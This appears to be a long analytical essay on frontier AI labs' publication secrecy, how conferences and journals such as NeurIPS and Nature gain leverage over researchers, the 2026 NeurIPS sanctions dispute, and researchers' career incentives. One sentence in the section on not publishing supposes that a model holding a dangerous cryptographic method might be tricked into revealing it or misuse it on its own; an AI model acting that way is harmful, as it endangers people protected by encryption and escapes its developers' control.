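A lab's own statements are weak evidence of its motives, since "safety" sounds better than "profit". Its choices tell outsiders more when the two motives would lead to different decisions:

| Situation | A lab protecting its lead would | A lab preventing harm would |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals already have a dangerous method, but the public does not | Have little reason to withhold it | Go on withholding it |
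| A new method makes models safer | Withhold it if it helps sales | Publish it |
| A fact is embarrassing but harmless | Withhold it | Disclose it |
| Independent experts ask to examine a method in confidence | Refuse or restrict them | Let them in |
| A dangerous model would sell well | Sell it | Delay or restrict it |

The first situation is the best test, because a lab gains almost nothing commercially by keeping quiet about something its rivals already know. Outsiders would seldom see a lab pass it, though, since they would need to know about a method that every lab was hiding. DeepMind faced a version of this situation with Chinchilla, and published partly because others already knew about the finding. Shevlane and Dafoe reject that justification because every researcher can say that someone else will soon publish. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole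 field to make.

OpenAI's record on the other tests is mixed. It published its technique for training GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests, as a lab concerned with safety would. But it didn't disclose how much energy it used to train the model, though that information could hardly have helped anyone do harm.

Legal risk complicates the comparison between competition and safety, because a lab might withhold a harmless fact on its lawyers' advice, regardless of what rivals could learn from it. Vincent asked Sutskever whether possible copyright claims were a reason for hiding GPT-4's training data. Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

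### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI posted *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay in which Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, disclosed how well its models since GPT-3.5 predict text. Labs usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki wrote that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgent need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

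The figures concern pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Testers give the model text it has not seen and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. Over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

OpenAI forecast this loss, the log-perplexity, in the GPT-4 report. Perplexity is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power of the log-perplexity. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the log-perplexity is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. The model's average uncertainty then equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

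Pachocki gave the values in the second column below. The third column, calculated from those values assuming natural logarithms, shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
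| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These small differences add up over a passage. At these average rates, the model at 0.76 would assign a correct 100-token passage about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 did.

The curve could help a competitor decide where to spend its computing budget. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, pointed out that pretraining had improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in those years must have come mostly from later stages of training and from reasoning. Starting with GPT-5.3, pretraining improved quickly again. Pachocki attributed the recent acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to automation.

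He did not say what the research had found. The essay gives no model sizes, training data, amounts of compute or algorithms, so a rival can see that OpenAI has found better methods but can't copy them. Bostrom treated openness about capabilities separately from openness about science and code because a lab can disclose what it is able to do without publishing how. He thought openness about capabilities would help society prepare, but that it might also intensify the race.

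Outsiders can't repeat the measurement either, because OpenAI used its internal code as the test text. The exception is Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same data with OpenAI's permission and reported a score of 0.819, close to that of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because both companies use the same tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

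Most labs' scores would not be comparable, because their models use different tokenizers. Suppose one tokenizer splits a file into 250 tokens and another splits it into 200. A model with an average loss of 0.80 per token on the first and a model with an average of 1.00 on the second have predicted the file equally well, since both have a total loss of 200. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead, which removes this problem, though labs would still need a shared test text.

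The same problem may affect OpenAI's curve. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for this. If the new tokens are longer, the later models look worse than they are, and the flat stretch after GPT-4 may partly result from the tokenizer change. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubted this.

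Even a perfect measure of how well a model predicts text would miss much of what makes the model dangerous. Pachocki acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, Andrew O'Shei (2026) objected that perplexity cannot predict what an AI agent will do once it has access to other systems. He proposed testing agents in isolated environments instead.

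These objections matter because Pachocki wanted limits as well as transparency. He proposed that developers agree on the limits, based on perplexity and other measures, and not cross them until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI. His example was a successor to the tools that now check a model's written reasoning. He did not say what the first limit should be, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that he also did not specify the safety milestone or who would verify it. Pachocki himself wrote that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score, so any limit would involve guesswork.

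The disclosure is evidence that OpenAI's safety motive was real, because the company gave up information it could have kept, for a stated safety purpose. But it may not have given up very much. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that the figures can't be all that commercially sensitive if OpenAI was willing to release them. OpenAI also stood to gain, because a steeply improving curve is good publicity and a common limit would restrain its rivals too. Most likely, OpenAI had a real safety motive and acted on it where doing so required only a moderate sacrifice.

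A rival's silence does not prove a commercial motive either. When Mowshowitz wrote on November 30, Anthropic had not published its own scores. It had recently listed on the stock market and was in a "quiet period" until December 14, and he thought securities law might make releasing new figures risky.

### Not publishing and not building

Pachocki's proposed limits would stop a developer from training a more powerful model. The safety argument for secrecy supports only a rule against publishing dangerous methods, which a lab can fully obey while continuing to develop and use them.

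If a lab's model discovered a fast way to factor very large numbers, the method would break much of the encryption that protects banks. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, relays unconfirmed rumours that labs have made such cryptographic discoveries. It half-jokingly says that keeping them secret is second best to never having built such systems. Secrecy would stop criminals from reading about the method, but they could still steal the model or trick it into revealing the method, and the model might misuse it on its own. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told *Science* that AI research risks accelerating dangerous models whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

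A norm against publishing can make a norm limiting what labs build harder to enforce. Someone has to check that labs respect the limit, and a lab that is expected to keep dangerous work secret has a respectable excuse for turning inspectors away. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly wrote in 2020 that openness lets outsiders see what projects labs are pursuing and hold them to account. Labs could avoid much of this conflict by reporting their progress while keeping their methods private, as OpenAI did with its perplexity figures, provided that outsiders could verify the reports.

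Conferences can enforce norms only about publishing. If NeurIPS rejects a paper because its method is too dangerous, the lab still has the method, and its competitors can't read about it in the proceedings.

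## What gives a conference leverage over researchers

*Conference leverage* is a conference's ability to change what researchers do by making acceptance, or another benefit it controls, depend on following its rules. It can influence how researchers work before they submit anything, if they expect the rules to affect whether their paper gets in. A conference has this leverage only if researchers submit the work and care whether it is accepted, the organisers are likely to notice and punish a breach, and no other outlet can serve the researchers as well.

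Any of these conditions can be missing while the others hold. A researcher at Google DeepMind may badly want a NeurIPS paper, expect strict reviewers and have nowhere better to send it. But if DeepMind blocks the paper, as it has reportedly done with some, the conference's rules never apply to it. An engineer with a secure job may submit a side project mainly to please a co-author. If the reviewers demand three weeks of extra work, the engineer can drop the paper.

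Even when researchers submit their work and want it accepted, a conference may not notice that it breaks the rules. In 2021, some NeurIPS submissions used datasets that their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, and the reviewers missed it. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji et al., 2021) reports that the organisers found these papers only late in the process, by searching submissions for the names of the datasets. Even a conference that catches every breach has little leverage over a group that can take the same paper to an equally respected venue with looser rules.

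### A simple model

The conditions fit into one inequality, which is an illustration and not an estimate. An author complies with a rule when

s × d × (V − A) > c

Here *s* is the chance that the author will submit the work, and *d* is the chance that a breach leads to rejection. *V* is the value of acceptance, *A* is the value of the best alternative outlet, and *c* is the burden of following the rule. Days of work are a useful unit for *V*, *A* and *c*. *V* = 100 then means the author would work 100 days for an acceptance.

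Suppose the rule is to get consent from everyone whose photograph appears in a dataset, which takes ten days. All the numbers below are invented:

| | Doctoral student | Frontier-lab researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of submission, s | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that a breach leads to rejection, d | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value of acceptance, V | 100 days | 40 days |
| Value of the best alternative, A | 40 days | 30 days |
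| Expected loss from a breach | 16.2 days | 0.3 days |
| Spends ten days on consent? | Yes | No |

A lab researcher who breaks the rule loses a couple of hours on average. Stricter enforcement would hardly help, because even if the conference caught every breach and rejected the paper (d = 1), the expected loss would be only one day.

The model also limits what a conference can demand. Since s and d are probabilities, the left side cannot exceed V − A, which is 60 days for the student and 10 for the lab researcher. If the conference's requirements would take more work than that, authors do better to go elsewhere, and the conference then has no influence over how they do the work.

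The chance of submission matters only for rules that authors must follow before they know whether they will submit. The consent requirement is such a rule, because researchers have to get consent while collecting the data. But they fill in a checklist at submission, when s is already 1, so the lab researcher's expected loss rises to three days. A researcher at a frontier lab could therefore complete the NeurIPS checklist carefully but have had almost no reason to think about the conference's rules during the research.

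The table's figures apply only if the conference would otherwise accept the paper. NeurIPS accepts only about a quarter of submissions, so a student with an average paper should divide the expected loss by about four. That reduces it to four days, which is too little to make the student comply. The model also leaves out conscience. Authors who think a rule is right will often follow it even if nobody checks, but the conference's power to reject them isn't why they do.

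At a company, the employer often decides s. A DeepMind researcher working on Gemini may need several approvals to publish, and if the company is likely to refuse, s is close to zero from the start, however much the researcher wants to publish. The managers who decide have less to lose from a conference's penalties than the author does, because the company keeps the method even if NeurIPS rejects the paper or bars its author from later meetings.

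### How often NeurIPS rejects papers on ethical grounds

The value of d depends on what conferences actually do when a paper breaks their ethics rules. NeurIPS published outcomes for the first two years of its ethics review and has since published mostly counts of flagged papers:

| Year | Submitted | Flagged | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 (only papers with strong technical reviews) | 7 | 4 |
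| 2021, main track | 9,122 | 265 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022, both tracks | 10,858 | 474 or 500 | Not given | Not given |
| 2023, both tracks | 13,321 | 502 | Not given | Not given |
| 2024, both tracks | 17,491 | 958 | Not given | Not given |

The 2020 outcomes come from the organisers' own account, quoted at length in *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020) also reported four rejections on ethical grounds. But *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022), a study of the 2021 ethics reviews, states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020. The organisers are probably the better source on their own decisions, though all four rejections did involve the technical reviewers.

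In 2021 NeurIPS began sending every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, including papers with no chance of acceptance, because it now wanted all their authors to get advice. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the goal was "not to police submissions, but instead to prompt reflection". NeurIPS rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds that year, and that paper needed changes too extensive to finish before the final version was due. It also rejected one paper from its separate datasets and benchmarks track, partly for ethical reasons.

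In the main track, this amounts to five rejections among 18,589 submissions over two years, or about one in 3,700. This rate doesn't give a value for d, because nobody knows how many of those papers broke the rules.

The 2021 experiment with two committees also gives a rough idea of how many breaches go unnoticed. Of the 882 papers that both committees reviewed, one flagged 23 for ethical problems and the other 22, but they had only three in common. Each committee therefore flagged about one in seven of the papers the other had flagged. If every flag was right, each would have missed about 86% of the papers with ethical problems.

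The real detection rate was probably higher than one in seven, because many flags were wrong. When two ethics reviewers examined a flagged paper, both said it had no ethical issue in about 35% of cases. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers because they disliked them, for example because the results were badly presented. Two committees rarely make the same mistake about the same paper, so mistaken flags reduce the overlap. Three papers are also too few for a reliable percentage. Still, an author who broke a rule in 2021 had a good chance that no reviewer would raise it.

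A flag seldom led to a penalty, either. NeurIPS rejected one of the 265 flagged papers on ethical grounds and set conditions for eight. Many of the others had only small problems or none, so the risk for an author with a serious breach was higher than these figures. But if d were 0.01, the student in the model would lose only about half a day on average by ignoring the consent rule. With enforcement that weak, neither doctoral students nor frontier researchers would have much to fear, so the two groups would differ much less than in the table.

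Conditional acceptance has worked much better as an incentive. All eight groups whose papers NeurIPS conditionally accepted in 2021 made the changes and got their papers in. The same year, NAACL, a conference on language processing, set conditions for seven papers and eventually accepted six, according to its *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021). Every condition in the model favoured the conferences, because these researchers had already submitted and were one step from a publication, and the organisers had told them exactly what would lose them their place.

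Organisers usually ask for modest changes under these conditions. In 2020 some authors had to rewrite their discussion of risks, and others had to remove a problematic dataset. In 2021, 52 papers were flagged for potential harmful uses, such as text generators suitable for disinformation campaigns. This was the most common reason for a flag, but ethics reviewers often just recommended that authors discuss the issue. An author with a better way to train a language model could satisfy most such requests by adding a paragraph, without changing the method.

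In 2022, some participants did not know whether a serious ethical problem could get a technically sound paper rejected. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) reported in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* that the question had come up during review and that they hoped to discuss it at the conference. Authors have little reason to fear a penalty if reviewers don't know whether it exists.

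Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical issues in 31 of the 81 flagged papers in the datasets track. They considered four serious enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance, and left the decision to that track's chairs. In the main track, reviewers had flagged 115 papers without selecting a type of concern, and 103 of those had no apparent problem. Luccioni and colleagues counted 500 flagged papers in the two tracks, while NeurIPS (2023) later put the 2022 total at 474.

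The share of papers flagged for ethics review at NeurIPS fell from 4.37% to 3.77% in 2023, which NeurIPS welcomed as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The fall could equally have meant that reviewers were using the flag differently, since they now had to name a specific concern. The rate rose to 5.48% in 2024, according to a NeurIPS (2024) fact sheet. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) gave the number of ethics reviewers, 641, but not the number of flagged papers. These figures don't show whether more flags have led to more rejections.

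The current procedure also limits how much authors can learn from each other's cases. NeurIPS does not publicly mark papers that reviewers have flagged, and it lets authors choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers. This protects people from unfair suspicion but makes the occasional penalty less useful as a warning.

Other conferences look similar. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, flagged 391 papers in 2024 and selected 75 for a full ethics review. Its ethics committee recommended rejecting four, according to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024).

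NeurIPS is much stricter about some other rules. For 2026, the chairs of its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used software to check whether authors were following the policy on using language models. NeurIPS (2026) reported that the chairs decided to reject 178 submissions without review, 18.4% of the total, and to ask for evidence of substantial human work on another 123. The 178 rejections are about 35 times the main track's ethics rejections for 2020 and 2021 combined. In 2025, when NeurIPS required each submission's authors to nominate one of themselves as a reviewer, it reversed decisions in 11 cases because a co-author had been grossly negligent in reviewing other people's papers.

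So a general reluctance to punish authors doesn't explain why ethics rejections are rare. Software can check thousands of papers for machine-written text, but judging whether a method will do more harm than good takes expertise and time, and experts often disagree. NeurIPS also has a direct interest in rules that keep its review process working. It has an immediate problem if reviewers stop doing their job, whereas the consequences fall mostly on other people if an accepted method later helps someone commit fraud.

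The ethics reviews may have had some effect even without penalties. Luccioni and colleagues wrote that Microsoft, DeepMind and Stanford had started their own internal reviews, citing the NeurIPS process as an impetus. They were describing the influence of a process they ran themselves, and gave few details. Still, an internal review can examine projects that the company never intends to publish.

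### Two papers in Nature

Journals' leverage depends on the same conditions, which *Nature* has tested with two well-known AI models. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a model from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs that predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. *Nature* normally expects authors to make the code behind their main results available, but it let DeepMind publish pseudocode instead, a step-by-step description that a computer cannot run. Other scientists could use the model only through a website that limited daily predictions and the kinds of molecule they could test.

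One of *Nature*'s reviewers, Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center, had asked for the code during the review but not received it. He and other scientists wrote the journal an open letter of protest, which more than 1,000 people signed. Days later, DeepMind promised to release the model for academic use within six months. It posted the code that November and let academics apply for the weights, but only for non-commercial work.

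*Nature* had most of what it needed to get the code before publication. DeepMind had submitted the paper and evidently wanted it in the journal, and the code was obviously missing. But the editors chose not to insist. They defended the exception in an editorial that month, arguing that much private research never reaches peer-reviewed journals and that journals should work with companies to change that. In the model's terms, the editors set d to zero, apparently because they feared that DeepMind's alternative was good enough for it to walk away.

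DeepMind released the code only after *Nature* had published the paper and could no longer refuse it. The pressure came from scientists who wanted to use AlphaFold 3 and whose good opinion DeepMind presumably valued. By November the Chinese company Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had released similar models, so keeping the code secret had also become less valuable. But those models can't explain why DeepMind promised the code in May, before either came out. The letter probably influenced DeepMind, at least on the timing.

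The other test was DeepSeek's R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. DeepSeek had less to keep secret because it had already posted the method and released the weights in January. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. One reviewer was Subbarao Kambhampati, the computer scientist who had commented on the secrecy around GPT-4.

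The reviewers got DeepSeek to describe its R1 model in less human terms and to say more about its training data and safety. *Nature* published the reviewers' reports alongside the paper and discussed some of the exchanges in an editorial. One reviewer objected that the paper said too little about safety tests, and DeepSeek added a section describing its tests and comparing R1 with other models. Reviewers also asked whether R1 had seen the benchmark problems during training. DeepSeek explained how it had tried to remove them and added results from tests published after R1's release.

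DeepSeek also addressed the suspicion that it had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, in a passage of the *Nature* paper's supplement quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*. DeepSeek wrote that it had trained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly, but DeepSeek said it had not deliberately added such text in the last phase of pretraining. This was more than it had disclosed in its report on the base model, though readers still can't check it without a list of the pages.

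The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes the computing system used for training and compares DeepSeek's algorithm with an older standard one. DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training at $294,000, not counting the base model.

DeepSeek faced doubts about how it had built R1, and it probably valued *Nature*'s approval because a preprint could not provide an endorsement from independent experts. That endorsement was worth some additional work, mostly explanations and tests, which were a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a trade secret. DeepSeek still did not release its full training data.

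The two cases are more alike than they look, because both companies gave *Nature* a fuller description of the method but withheld what they thought too valuable to release, at least until after publication. The journal obtained much useful information from DeepSeek, but it didn't change how DeepSeek had built R1. People had been downloading and using the model for eight months by the time the paper appeared, so if a reviewer had discovered a serious danger, *Nature* could have rejected the paper but not recalled the weights.

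### The 2026 sanctions dispute

In 2026, researchers threatened to withdraw from NeurIPS. On March 23, the conference had released a handbook that tied submissions to compliance with US sanctions, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI conference tightens sanctions compliance snaring Chinese tech giants* (2026). The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* reported that the rule effectively barred researchers at companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC from submitting papers.

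US law appears to be less restrictive. According to Caixin Global, the Treasury's sanctions office said in 2004 that Americans could provide ordinary peer review and copyediting for authors under sanctions. Rewriting the substance of such an author's paper, or co-writing a paper with them, could be illegal.

On March 25, the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or provide it with academic services. The China Association for Science and Technology, an influential national body, then said it would stop accepting funding applications connected with the conference. It accused NeurIPS of politicising academic exchange (Tang, 2026, *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*). Nan Jiang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who had reviewed for NeurIPS since 2020, declined to review this year.

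The organisers apologised on March 27, two days after the federation's appeal, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026). NeurIPS says in its notice that it had linked by mistake to a government tool covering far more restrictions than the conference has to follow. It blames a miscommunication with its lawyers and says its corrected policy matches that of other international conferences. The notice mentions researchers' alarm but not the boycott.

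The boycott probably made NeurIPS act faster, given the dates, but it may not have changed the final policy. If the link was a mistake, the organisers had good reason to correct it as soon as anyone pointed it out. A rule that the conference wanted, or that US law required, would have been a harder test of what a threatened boycott can achieve.

The threat was credible because NeurIPS depends on researchers as both authors and reviewers, who are often the same people. An individual author has almost no leverage, because the conference rejects three-quarters of submissions anyway, but the two Chinese organisations could address a large part of the field at once. CAST could also withhold money and influence which papers count towards a scientist's career.

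The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that, even after the apology, CAST still would not count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing scientists, and that Chinese researchers were debating whether to submit at all. This matters for capabilities research in particular because Chinese companies are among the few frontier developers that still submit such research to conferences.

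CAST's decision also affects researchers who do submit, because it lowers the value of acceptance. Suppose the student in the model works in China and acceptance is now worth 50 days instead of 100. The expected loss from ignoring the consent rule then falls from 16.2 days to 2.7. The student no longer has enough reason to spend ten days getting consent, even though NeurIPS hasn't changed its ethics rules or how it enforces them.

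## Whether frontier researchers still need conference prestige

A researcher at a frontier lab may want conference papers to get hired, keep a university career possible, or earn the respect of other researchers. Conferences have leverage over this person only if nothing else, such as money, a blog post or work on a famous model, would serve those purposes equally well. Some researchers who insist on publishing would be content with a preprint, so they depend more on their employer's permission than on any conference.

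Most of what outsiders know about this at frontier labs is anecdotal. The careful studies concern other scientists, many of them biologists.

### What scientists give up to publish

Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, tested whether scientists accept lower salaries from employers who let them publish. Comparing different people's salaries can give the wrong answer, because companies that allow publishing tend to employ better scientists, who can command more money. Suppose an outstanding biologist could earn $80,000 in a job that allows publishing or $100,000 in one that doesn't, while an average biologist could earn $48,000 or $60,000. Either would give up 20% of their salary to publish. But if the outstanding biologist takes the job that allows publishing and the average one takes the job that doesn't, comparing their salaries makes it look as if jobs that allow publishing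 pay $20,000 more.

Stern avoided this problem by comparing several job offers made to the same person. Between June 1998 and June 1999 he surveyed biologists, mostly postdoctoral researchers, who were looking for permanent jobs. Sixty-six of them had received at least two research offers, for a total of 166. He had detailed enough answers on 123 offers to fit an equation of this form:

ln(salary) = θᵢ + β × P + other terms

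Here *P* is 1 if the offer allowed publishing and 0 if it did not. Each scientist *i* has a constant θᵢ, which accounts for whatever makes that person worth more to employers in general, so β measures the difference between offers to the same scientist that did and did not allow publishing.

Without the separate constants, β was 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. With them it was −0.27, so a job allowing publication paid about 24% less than one forbidding it (*e* to the power −0.27 is about 0.76). Stern's summary puts the discount at 25%. The average offer was a little over $60,000, so publishing cost these biologists roughly $15,000 a year.

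Stern also considered that open companies might pay more, because a company whose scientists publish may hear about outside discoveries sooner and could share the resulting profits with its staff. The discount suggests that the scientists' wish to publish outweighed any such effect.

The estimate depends on at most about a dozen jobs that forbade publishing, because more than 90% of the 123 offers allowed it. When Stern left out university jobs, the discount was smaller and only marginally significant. He accounted for stock options, bonuses and promotion prospects, but the few jobs that forbade publishing could easily have differed from the rest in some other way.

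Later surveys found that scientists vary a great deal in how much they want to publish. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would have given it up for no extra pay. Candidates from top universities, and those who thought highly of their own ability, wanted more money to give up publishing. They also wanted higher salaries even from employers that allowed it.

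People who choose industry may care less about publishing to begin with. Doctoral students who preferred industrial jobs showed a weaker "taste for science" and more concern for salary and resources than those who preferred universities, according to Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*

### Whether the discount applies to AI pay

*Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, a 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security, puts the discount at roughly 20% and treats it as a general fact about industrial research. They use it to argue that universities can attract AI researchers by offering intellectual freedom and recognition. They also mention a reported offer from Meta of $250 million over four years to one researcher. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Most lab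 researchers earn far less than these offers.

Stern's result could apply to such pay in two ways. If researchers will give up a fixed percentage of their salary to publish, the person with Meta's offer of $62.5 million a year would give up over $15 million a year. If publishing is instead worth a fixed sum, they would give up only $15,000 in 1999 dollars, which is about $30,000 today, or 0.05% of the offer. Stern's data can't show which is closer, because the biologists' offers fell within a much narrower range. The fixed sum seems more plausible for the highest salaries, since it is hard to imagine publishing being worth $15 million a year to anyone.

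The discount also depends on how many people employers need. If a third of likely recruits don't mind giving up publishing, a small secretive lab can hire only them and pay nothing extra. As it grows, it has to hire people who mind more. OpenAI's research and engineering staff has grown by about 97% a year since 2022 and Anthropic's by 152%, according to figures from the data company Zeki that Nolan reports. On this reasoning, the labs should now be paying more than they did in 2022 to compensate researchers for not publishing. Pay has risen, but competition for a small number of experienced people would have raised it anyway.

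### Getting hired

Young researchers evidently think conferences can help them get a job. At ICML in Seoul in July 2026, young PhDs were constantly lined up around OpenAI's booth to talk to the company, according to The Information. This shows that OpenAI recruits at conferences, but anyone who registers can join the line, so it doesn't show that OpenAI chooses people because a conference accepted their papers.

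There is better evidence that companies hire people with strong publication records. Schneier and Sanders cite a model by Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025), based on data from nearly seven million papers. It estimates that highly cited researchers with about five years' experience were 100 times as likely to leave for industry within a year as ten-year veterans with average citations. The two groups differ in both experience and citations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Citations also come from preprints, not just conference papers, and a talented researcher might have been hired without a strong citation record.

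Matt Deitke, whom press reports named as the recipient of Meta's $250 million offer, had won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS 2022. He had also co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers, work that was probably closer to what Meta wanted.

Others have been hired for work that no conference had reviewed. Keller Jordan described Muon, a method for adjusting a model's parameters during training, in a blog post in December 2024. He had already used it in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, so other people could check that it worked. OpenAI hired him around then, and Moonshot later used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2. A blog post can evidently replace a conference paper if the result is easy to test, but one case doesn't show how often this happens.

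Researchers who already work at a frontier lab have ways to prove themselves other than conference papers. Former colleagues know what they did, and people often move in groups. When John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, two other members of the AlphaFold team soon followed him. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer the same month. He had helped lead the work on Gemini and had co-written the 2017 transformer paper, so OpenAI knew who he was without another conference paper. The employer's name can help too. Sifted reports that many AI engineers still think DeepMind looks excellent on a CV.

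Contributor lists are less useful to junior staff. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people, so an outsider can learn almost nothing about what someone did from seeing their name there. A conference paper with five authors gives a much better idea, particularly if the person is listed first.

A public record can also help researchers who don't intend to leave. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who now works at Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff were asking him for jobs because their managers had told them this was the way to get promoted (quoted in TechRepublic, *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules*, 2025). If he is right, staff need outside offers to advance, and published work is one way to get them. But he was recruiting for a competitor, so he had reason to make DeepMind look bad.

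His main complaint was about non-compete clauses, which prevent some DeepMind staff from joining a competitor for months after they resign. Some senior researchers must wait a year, on full pay. Google told Business Insider that its contracts met market standards and that it used the clauses selectively. The clauses make publication limits harder to resist, because researchers who object have to wait before joining a rival. Non-compete clauses can be legal in Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, but California does not enforce them. A researcher in London may therefore have much less power to insist on publishing than an equally keen one in San Francisco.

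Conferences probably matter most before the first job at a lab. Doctoral students need to show strangers what they can do, and most have not worked on a famous model. Once a lab hires them, that reason weakens. In *The Price of Silence* (2011), Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would want in otherwise identical jobs with different publishing rules. Those who valued papers mainly for help in getting a job wanted less extra money to give up publishing than those who wanted to advance knowledge. A frontier lab already offers the salary that the first group hoped papers would help them get, so it can easily compensate them for not publishing.

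If frontier researchers need conference prestige less, conferences lose leverage over them, since conferences are especially useful to people who want credentials. People who mainly want to advance knowledge are harder to sway with prestige, and they can often advance it faster with a preprint.

### Keeping a university career open

University hiring committees count conference papers, so someone who spends five years on Gemini without publishing may have little to show them. An anonymous researcher told the Financial Times, in a remark repeated by ITdaily, that not being able to publish ends a research career. The researcher probably had university hiring partly in mind, but it is unclear from the remark whether they meant a career at a university or at another company.

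Semafor's *Laude Institute ramps efforts to bring more AI research to light* (2025) reports that, before ChatGPT, it was generally understood that academics who joined technology companies could keep publishing. They could earn a higher salary for a few years and return to academia with an up-to-date publication record. Someone who takes a job doing secret research today runs a greater risk of being unable to return, and that risk grows with each year away.

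But the option is also worth less than it was, because the pay gap has widened. Heath (2026) reports that labs paid two to three times as much as universities a decade ago and now pay more than ten times as much. A researcher who chose a university gave up between half and two-thirds of the lab salary then, and would give up more than 90% now. Stern's discount is only about a quarter of the salary, so for universities to compete, AI researchers would have to value the freedom to publish far more than his biologists did, or universities would have to offer much else.

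In *The billionaire paying AI researchers to stay out of Big Tech*, Heath discusses researchers who turn down millions to stay in academia. The billionaire is Andy Konwinski, co-founder of the data company Databricks and the AI search company Perplexity. He put $100 million of his own money into the Laude Institute, a nonprofit that funds computer science research and announced its first "slingshots" grants in autumn 2025. Konwinski wants academics to publish more openly because frontier labs are publishing less, and he told The Information that there were "defend-democracy reasons" for open research to survive.

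Konwinski finds people to fund, which shows that some able researchers still value open work. But little money is available to keep them doing it. His whole commitment is less than half of the package Meta reportedly offered to one person. The grants pay for research and aren't meant to match lab salaries, so they mostly help people who already wanted to stay.

Nobody seems to have published figures on how many frontier-lab researchers later apply for university jobs, or how often a gap in their publications counts against them. Universities might well overlook the gap in a famous researcher's record. A hiring committee considering a junior researcher whose best work is secret would have to rely on letters from colleagues who may not be free to describe that work.

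### Recognition and the departures from DeepMind

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, has given the clearest first-hand account of leaving a frontier lab over publishing. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he explained why he was moving from DeepMind to Anthropic after seven years at Google. He wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder, and that he had managed to publish only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He disagreed with DeepMind's leadership, not with his colleagues or immediate managers. He posted this in March 2025, about four weeks before the Financial Times report on DeepMind's embargoes.

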